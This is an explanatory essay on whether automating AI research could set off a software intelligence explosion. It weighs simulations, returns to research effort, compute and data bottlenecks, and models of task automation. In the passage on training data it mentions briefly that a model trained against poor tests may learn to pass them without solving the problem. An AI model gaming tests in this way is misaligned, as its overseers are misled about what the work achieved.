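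These problems affect r as well as the starting pace. In the calculation from OpenAI's staff and compute, r would be about 2 instead of about 1 if software improved tenfold a year instead of threefold. But if much of the tenfold gain came from larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it, and r after full automation would be lower. The post's author thinks that, on balance, these findings make a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had believed, though he still sees about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in a single year.

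### Simulating the years after full automation

With so much uncertainty in every input, a single calculation can't show the range of outcomes. Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore ran many simulations with different inputs, which they describe in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. They draw the inputs from these ranges:

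| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In one analysis, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The chances of the same progress fitting into four months are about 40% and 10%. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and about another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

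Davidson and Houlden assume that chips and software have each contributed half of recent AI progress. In their simulations, the number and quality of chips stay fixed, so software has to supply the chips' half too. Three years of AI progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace, and ten years requires twenty. If the company kept adding chips, which seems likely, overall progress would be faster than the simulations show.

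The immediate speed-up alone would give nearly the same two headline chances, even if the pace never changed again. A year would bring three years of AI progress if software progress became six times as fast and stayed there, and ten years if it became 20 times as fast. The simulations draw the speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so about 60% of draws are above six and about 17% are above 20. At the median inputs, feedback is weak, and each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace by only about 3.5% at first. Feedback matters a great deal in the simulations with a high r, but in others r is below 1 and progress slows down after the immediate speed-up.

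The evidence for the jump is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from twofold to 20-fold and averaged fivefold, which implies about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. A simple economic calculation gives a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought uses a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easiest improvements before full automation.

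The median for r depends on a chain of judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. They raise it to about 4 to allow for improvements after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get larger machines to find new methods for, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but the result is so close to 1 that changing any of them could move it below 1. Without the doubling, for example, r would be about 0.6.

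Forethought estimates how far software could improve by comparing AI with people. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations and that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28. On those assumptions, AI software could become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person's efficiency at learning. Forethought then multiplies this by a further 10,000 to 10 billion for advantages that people lack, such as better teaching material and the ability to learn for thousands of years. It admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The largest past software gain it cites is about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

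Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI that makes great progress without a corresponding increase in effective compute. Their simulations could not have produced any other answer because they assume the limits of software are at most 16 years of progress away, so the conclusion is only as strong as that guess. Thirty years of progress at the recent rate would require a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency, and nobody has described where so large a gain could come from.

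They also tried starting earlier, with AI that speeds up research only slightly at first and improves over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at about 60%, but the chance of fitting in ten rose to about 30%. They attribute the increase to their inputs, which give software more room to improve and a higher r at the earlier date. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model changed the results by only a few percentage points, but there they assume that developers can keep shortening training runs as progress speeds up.

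### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect growth of this kind. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Because such growth would be extraordinary, he thinks its defenders must provide strong evidence for it. He finds that two of the leading defenders, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have not.

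Chalmers argued in 2010 that small differences in people's abilities seem to lead to large differences in what they can design. An AI system somewhat more intelligent than its designers might therefore design a successor that improved on it by an even larger margin. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. Alan Turing was much better than most people at designing computers, but that doesn't show how much more intelligent a machine he could have built. Even if the pattern held among people, it might not hold far beyond human ability.

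Bostrom's argument is closer to the model with r. In *Superintelligence*, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He considers a case where intelligence had been doubling every 18 months under constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. In the Jones model, this is the case where β is zero and ideas never get harder to find. With λ at 1 and software initially improving threefold a year, the pace would then rise tenfold in about ten months instead of two and a half years.

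According to another *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objects that hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years while machine intelligence has grown much more slowly. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, must then have been rising. He is right that Bostrom's assumption is too generous, and research effort also grew, because the chip industry kept hiring more researchers. But an explosion only requires the difficulty of finding new ideas to grow more slowly than the research workforce.

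Chips are a good example. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. There was no explosion, because better chips did not replace the people who designed them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* discusses a similar reply by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still feed on itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Diminishing returns are only one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt, so this reply doesn't answer his whole case.

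His point about intelligence is harder to assess because intelligence has no natural unit. Each doubling of a chess program's computing speed has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in speed produces steady growth in ratings. But the same growth in skill is exponential when measured by the ratio of the player's score to a fixed opponent's. A player who is 400 rating points ahead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and one who is 800 ahead scores about a hundred. r depends on how much more research the improved systems can do, which rating points don't measure.

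Thorstad's argument raises a problem for the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. If training a model twice as efficiently made it only slightly better at research, effort would grow more slowly than efficiency. A company could use the gain to run more copies instead, but copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

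*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. This claim is more modest than the one Thorstad attacks, and it fits the evidence on r better. If AI made a few years' progress in one year, safety reviews could fall behind, even if AI didn't become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

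Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since AI progress depends on several inputs and the slowest could hold back the rest. The basic model with r doesn't capture this, because research effort is its only input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that allowing for a fixed supply of compute for experiments could cut each of their estimates of r to about a third of its value, which would put them all below 1.

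## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips for their experiments, or a hundred per person. It then starts running 20 million AI researchers on its other chips. A hundred researchers now have to share each experimental chip. If the only way to find out whether an idea works is to train a model and test it, most of them will spend their time waiting.

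AI research needs experiments, which run on chips, and adding more researchers does not add more chips. Tom Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) he calls this shortage of compute the best objection to it. A company could plan its experiments better and waste less compute, but sceptics, as Davidson presents them, reply that this helps only until there is no waste left. They argue that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

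### Three uses for the same chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the compute a developer needs for training, for running AI researchers and for experiments, because a shortage of each has a different effect. Without enough compute for training, a developer can't turn a better algorithm into a full-size model. Without enough for running models, it has fewer AI researchers. If it lacks compute for experiments, it has plenty of researchers, but they can't test their ideas.

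Experiments seem to take most of the compute used for AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A company can move chips from one use to another. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. But a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments.

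### How a fixed input sets a ceiling

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L stand for research labour, from people and AI systems together, and K for the compute available for experiments. Research effort F is then

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ).

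Suppose K, L and F all equal 1 today, and L grows while K stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which at σ = 0.7 is 2^2.33, or about 5. The table shows how far research effort would rise with equal weights.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
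|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

The ceiling on research effort is lower if compute matters more than labour. If compute has a weight of two thirds, unlimited labour raises research effort only 2.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.7, and fivefold when it is 0.8.

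Even a low ceiling would let progress speed up for a while. Suppose software is improving threefold a year, σ is 0.7, and unlimited AI labour suddenly makes progress five times as fast. If each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that the same effort can achieve, progress returns to its original pace once software is five times as efficient, after about nine months, and then keeps slowing. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI similarly claimed that with σ at 0.7, an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

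### What four companies' spending suggests

The figure of 0.7 comes from data on American factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method estimates σ from how much more compute per researcher companies buy when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price falls by 10% and compute per researcher rises by about 20%, σ is about 2, and compute easily replaces labour. If compute per researcher hardly changes, σ is close to zero.

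Most of the data required some guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute by the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

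In Whitfill and Wu's baseline, σ is 2.58, so there is no ceiling. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their spending. In the alternative, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs instead of raw compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

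The result reverses because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment of the same relative size then costs a hundred times as much. If compute is measured in calculations, a company that keeps buying it seems to be taking advantage of a lower price, but if it is measured in large experiments, the company seems to be paying a hundred times the old price because its staff can't do without them.

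Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, the number of large experiments in the data never changes, so the estimate near zero depends entirely on how headcounts moved. Whitfill and Wu admit that it could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third fraction is also doubtful, since the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A wrong fraction would not affect the result if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell to 0.89, which implies a ceiling of about 300 with equal weights.

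Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A good estimate of σ would be useful because σ also determines what sustained acceleration requires. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, a fixed supply of experimental compute doesn't change the requirement that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight on labour. That threshold is 2 if labour and compute have equal weights and 3 if compute's weight is two thirds. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, and if they did, human researchers could have set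 off an explosion by themselves.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They are unsure whether experiments need this.

Davidson expects AI researchers to get by with smaller experiments, because they could test an idea on a series of small models and extrapolate to a large one. Past research gives this some support. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute each took to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s, a common AI chip, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The inventors of the Transformer used a single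 machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the 36 needed hardly any calculation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to check that they ran well.

But the experiments are getting bigger. Barnett found that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed hardly any. Experiments have not had to grow as fast as training runs for the largest models, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Still, if each experiment needed 2.5 times as much compute every year, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run only 40% as many each year as the year before. Barnett's figures also understate the compute used for research, because they leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and any innovations that closed companies kept secret.

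Extrapolating from small models has gone wrong before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. The rules gave too little weight to data, partly because they were derived from small models. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the mistake in 2022. At the sizes the OpenAI researchers tested, the old and new rules gave similar results, so nobody could have seen the difference there. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the compute budgets of 2023, assuming developers had been following the old rules.

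### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold efficiency gain. Adding published estimates for others, such as better data, still left the total below a hundredfold.

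Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that, like the Transformer, help more as training runs get larger. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold, the corrected rules for data 3.7-fold, and everything else they include 2.6-fold. Counted in doublings, the switch and the corrected rules make up 88% of the total.

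This is better evidence for the sceptics than economic estimates from factories. If an algorithm's advantage appears only in large training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips may miss it in small experiments, and may be unable to exploit it even if somebody finds it. The finding also weakens one of Davidson's arguments. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But if much of that progress came from training ever larger models with a few good ideas, it is weak evidence of what researchers could do without larger models.

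The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain is mostly extrapolation. They did not study reinforcement learning, improvements made after 2023, or the training that teaches models to reason at length.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for ones that don't need it. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms, as some university laboratories with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, but a company with millions of AI researchers and no prospect of new chips would have a strong incentive to search for them.

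### Getting more out of each experiment

AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. If nine out of ten experiments teach a company nothing, avoiding all nine would let it run ten times as many useful experiments with the same compute. The sceptics can accept this, because the company can make this gain only once. A tenfold gain is also optimistic, since researchers run experiments because they can't predict the results.

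More efficient algorithms might keep helping. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Davidson thinks this removes the basis of the objection, which assumed that one input stays fixed.

The sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run. If a useful experiment takes 1% of the company's compute, the company can run a hundred at a time, however efficient its software is. Better algorithms would make the models in those experiments more capable, but wouldn't let the company run more of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are enough. They clearly are for some work, such as making a calculation run faster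 on the same chip, but they may not be for finding an advance as important as the Transformer.

Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, and that progress can continue if just one avoids the bottleneck. AI systems could write better training data, or better software for using finished models. The sceptics can answer that each route may soon stop yielding improvements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but that progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

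### Estimates from the rest of the economy

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of σ for labour and physical capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values imply that unlimited AI labour would make software progress between 2 and 100 times as fast. He gives several reasons to doubt that the estimates are a good guide to AI research.

The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. This is a good reason to doubt that the estimates would still hold, but they could understate the bottleneck as easily as overstate it.

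The data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability or speed. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times as fast. If these guesses are right, they suggest that talent can make up for a good deal of compute. A sixfold gain would still be below the ceiling at σ = 0.8.

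Over longer periods, labour seems to replace capital more easily. One explanation is that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit an abundance of workers. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so σ would quickly approach 1. The sceptics can reply that businesses also use that time to build new equipment, which a company with a fixed stock of chips can't do. Davidson notes that enough AI researchers could in principle replace experiments altogether by working through the calculations in their own reasoning. But that reasoning also runs on chips, and it would use far more compute than the experiments do.

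Davidson bases his own range for σ on his view that the ceilings are implausibly low. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited brilliant colleagues, he thinks progress could become at least ten times as fast, and probably thirty. This puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. Nobody has worked with unlimited brilliant colleagues, so it is hard to say who is right.

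Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. But under his formula, a thousandfold increase in research labour raises research effort only about tenfold at σ = 0.83, compared with 32-fold at σ = 1, so about two thirds of the gain is lost to the bottleneck. He defines an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware, and puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%.

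### Better chips and more of them

A company's supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to the compute for experiments, so a ceiling of five times today's pace would rise to about 16 times after a year of such growth. The added compute helps much less if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because those runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips.

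AI could also speed up the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops that would be slower than the one in software. In the first, AI systems take over research on chip technology at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips then make it possible to run more and better AI systems to do the research. In the second, robots build and operate the chip factories, which increases the number of chips.

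| Feedback loop | What AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop could sustain acceleration by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

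The delays and chances are Forethought's rough estimates from March 2025, and the chances leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops have better odds because their returns are better. For chip research, r has been about 5, and if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. The loops could also overlap. Forethought puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three.

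A shortage of compute might therefore postpone an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Forethought describes a scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold, progress slows, and it accelerates again only as AI-designed chips and new factories come into use. The wait might be shorter than today's delays suggest, since some new chip designs can go into production without changes to the factory and AI could find faster ways to build. It might also be longer, because developers have to pay for the chips and find somewhere to put them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

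Having to wait for better chips would also affect who holds power. A single American company could go through a software intelligence explosion with the chips it already owned. If it needed better chips, it would need factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so the people who run the factories and build the machines would keep some leverage.

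## Data, tasks AI cannot do, and waiting time

Even a company with plenty of chips could run short of training data, need people for tasks its AI can't do, or have to wait months for each new model. Tasks that AI can't do are the most serious obstacle, because they could stop an acceleration altogether if AI took them over too slowly. A data shortage would probably only slow an acceleration, unless it kept AI from learning some of those tasks. Waiting for new models would also only slow it, as long as companies can keep shortening the wait.

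### Training data after the internet

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, much of it from the internet. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that, on current trends, developers will be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers use more text per model than is efficient for training, which they may do because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress.

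Finding more text would not delay the shortage for long, because demand grows so quickly. If training sets grew threefold a year, a tenfold increase in the supply would delay the shortage by only about two years.

In mathematics and programming, developers can already train models without human-written solutions. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If the model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, a hundred attempts produce about five correct solutions. Someone may still have to supply the final answer, or tests that a piece of code must pass, but the model can learn methods that nobody has demonstrated. However, it learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and if the tests are poor, it may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

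Chan and colleagues think this method suits AI research, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped. But in an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought points out that there is far more data on writing code than on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. It may take months to find out whether such a judgement was good. Companies could record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the work, but this would take time because AI research is varied. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research, but doubts it would stop an acceleration after that.

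### Slow, noisy and costly feedback

In a field such as biology, AI may have to learn from experiments. If tests run one after another, a program that takes a minute to test can be tested 1,440 times a day, but a cell experiment that takes two weeks can be run only 26 times a year. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it has to pay for each one, and it has to wait for an experiment to finish before using the results to plan the next.

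Chance can also make results misleading. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof in one attempt, but if a better treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, researchers need to try each treatment about 1,500 times to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

Forethought suggests getting around a shortage of data with a learning algorithm that needs much less of it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, used the same learning algorithm to master both chess and Go, even though a system that has only learned chess can't play Go. Similarly, AI researchers could develop a better algorithm on digital tasks, then use it to learn other jobs from as few examples as a person needs. Forethought thinks companies could gather those examples in a few months.

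It is reasonable to hope that AI will need less data to learn jobs that many people already do well, since those people can teach it. Learning faster helps less when nobody knows the answer yet. A better learner might need ten experiments instead of a thousand, but each would still take two weeks. Such delays would hold back medicine much more than AI research.

### When people have nothing left to teach

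AI companies now pay for expertise as well as text. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from, and the start-up Mechanize turns existing software into practice tasks. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. It could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result, so that the next version reaches an equally good answer sooner. Forethought expects this to work but to cost more than copying experts.

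Training data would also be scarce for new methods. Today's models learned how the Transformer works partly from the millions of posts and large amount of code people have written about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next model might have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. AI could then match human researchers at using existing methods but fall behind them at using methods that AI invented. AI could write many varied examples to fill the gap, but models trained only on AI-written data often do worse than models also trained on human data.

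Forethought argues that these problems would slow every stage by roughly the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each is still quicker than the last.

The argument depends on the extra effort staying the same. If it grew by half at every stage, the same improvements would take 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, so progress would slow down. Forethought suggests it would stay constant because every generation after the first would lack human examples in the same way, but nobody has measured it. Some indirect evidence suggests the extra effort may be small. In many areas, training data is already close to the best that people can produce, and progress may not have slowed there.

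### How the remaining tasks limit the rest

Suppose a research project takes a person ten days, nine for coding and analysis and one for deciding what to try. If AI does the nine days' work instantly, the project takes one day. Making the AI a thousand times better at coding would save no more time. For the project to take a tenth of a day, a hundredth of the original time, AI would also have to take over nine tenths of the deciding.

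Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it ever did, however productive factories become. As other work gets cheaper, the work that hasn't improved takes up a growing share of total cost. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a model of automation in which production requires many tasks and none can fully replace another. Rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth if essential ones lag behind, so they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

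Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, applies their model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli wants to avoid the Jones model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency too, because Tadepalli treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones. The number of people and the stock of chips that run AI researchers both stay fixed. If people supply L units of research labour and AI supplies X, the most research they can do together is

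R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ, which is below 1, describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. The formula holds while AI has more labour per task than people do. If AI has less, people help with its tasks and R is L + X. Even with unlimited AI labour, R can't exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the result of this formula at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Research output is 1 when people work without AI.

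| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 958 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in its labour, from 10 to 1,000 times the human amount, raises research output by about a third. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% does not increase output, because the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

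The ceiling of 366 at 90% is much higher than the tenfold gain in the ten-day project because here extra work on AI's tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work. With unlimited coding, for instance, researchers could try many ideas and choose among them less carefully. Without this substitution, the ceiling would be ten.

### Why both have to improve quickly

To find out whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli has to specify how research improves AI. He uses the Jones equation for the level of AI technology, with λ for the effect of adding researchers at the same time and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The returns to research are then

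efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling imposed by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. A software intelligence explosion occurs only if both exceed 1, and the lower of the two eventually determines how quickly progress accelerates.

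In this model, AI never does all of the research, but the share left to people keeps shrinking, and an explosion can still occur if it shrinks quickly enough. This condition is easier to check with current data than one that starts from full automation, because nobody has to guess what a company without human researchers would be like.

Tadepalli estimates that each year efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold and research labour at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

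Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then estimates how much research work consists of tasks of each length. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. Software progress alone would then reduce the share of work that only humans can do by about 69% a year, and a reduction of a little under 30% would be enough.

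He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges he found in published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improves quickly enough but efficiency doesn't. In 7%, only efficiency improves quickly enough, and in the remaining 7%, neither does. At the central estimates, slowing efficiency progress by 6% would prevent an explosion.

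### How much the estimates can bear

The capability estimate is based on few long tasks, so it is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli had 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When he fitted the same curve to only the tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automated about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. That would lower capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also could not substitute for one another at all, returns would fall to about 0.5.

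Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But AI might be bad at some short tasks, such as seeing that an idea isn't worth pursuing, which may take an experienced researcher only a minute. METR's tasks probably underrepresent this kind of work because they have a clear scope and automatic scoring.

The efficiency estimate is even less certain. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of falling prices, which suggests that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 each year. That figure alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. He gives a sixth of the weight to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale of training. Those gains are only about 9% a year and would give returns of about 0.1. Counting compute for experiments as a research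 input would lower his central estimate from 1.07 to 0.8.

An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and he took the inputs from different periods.

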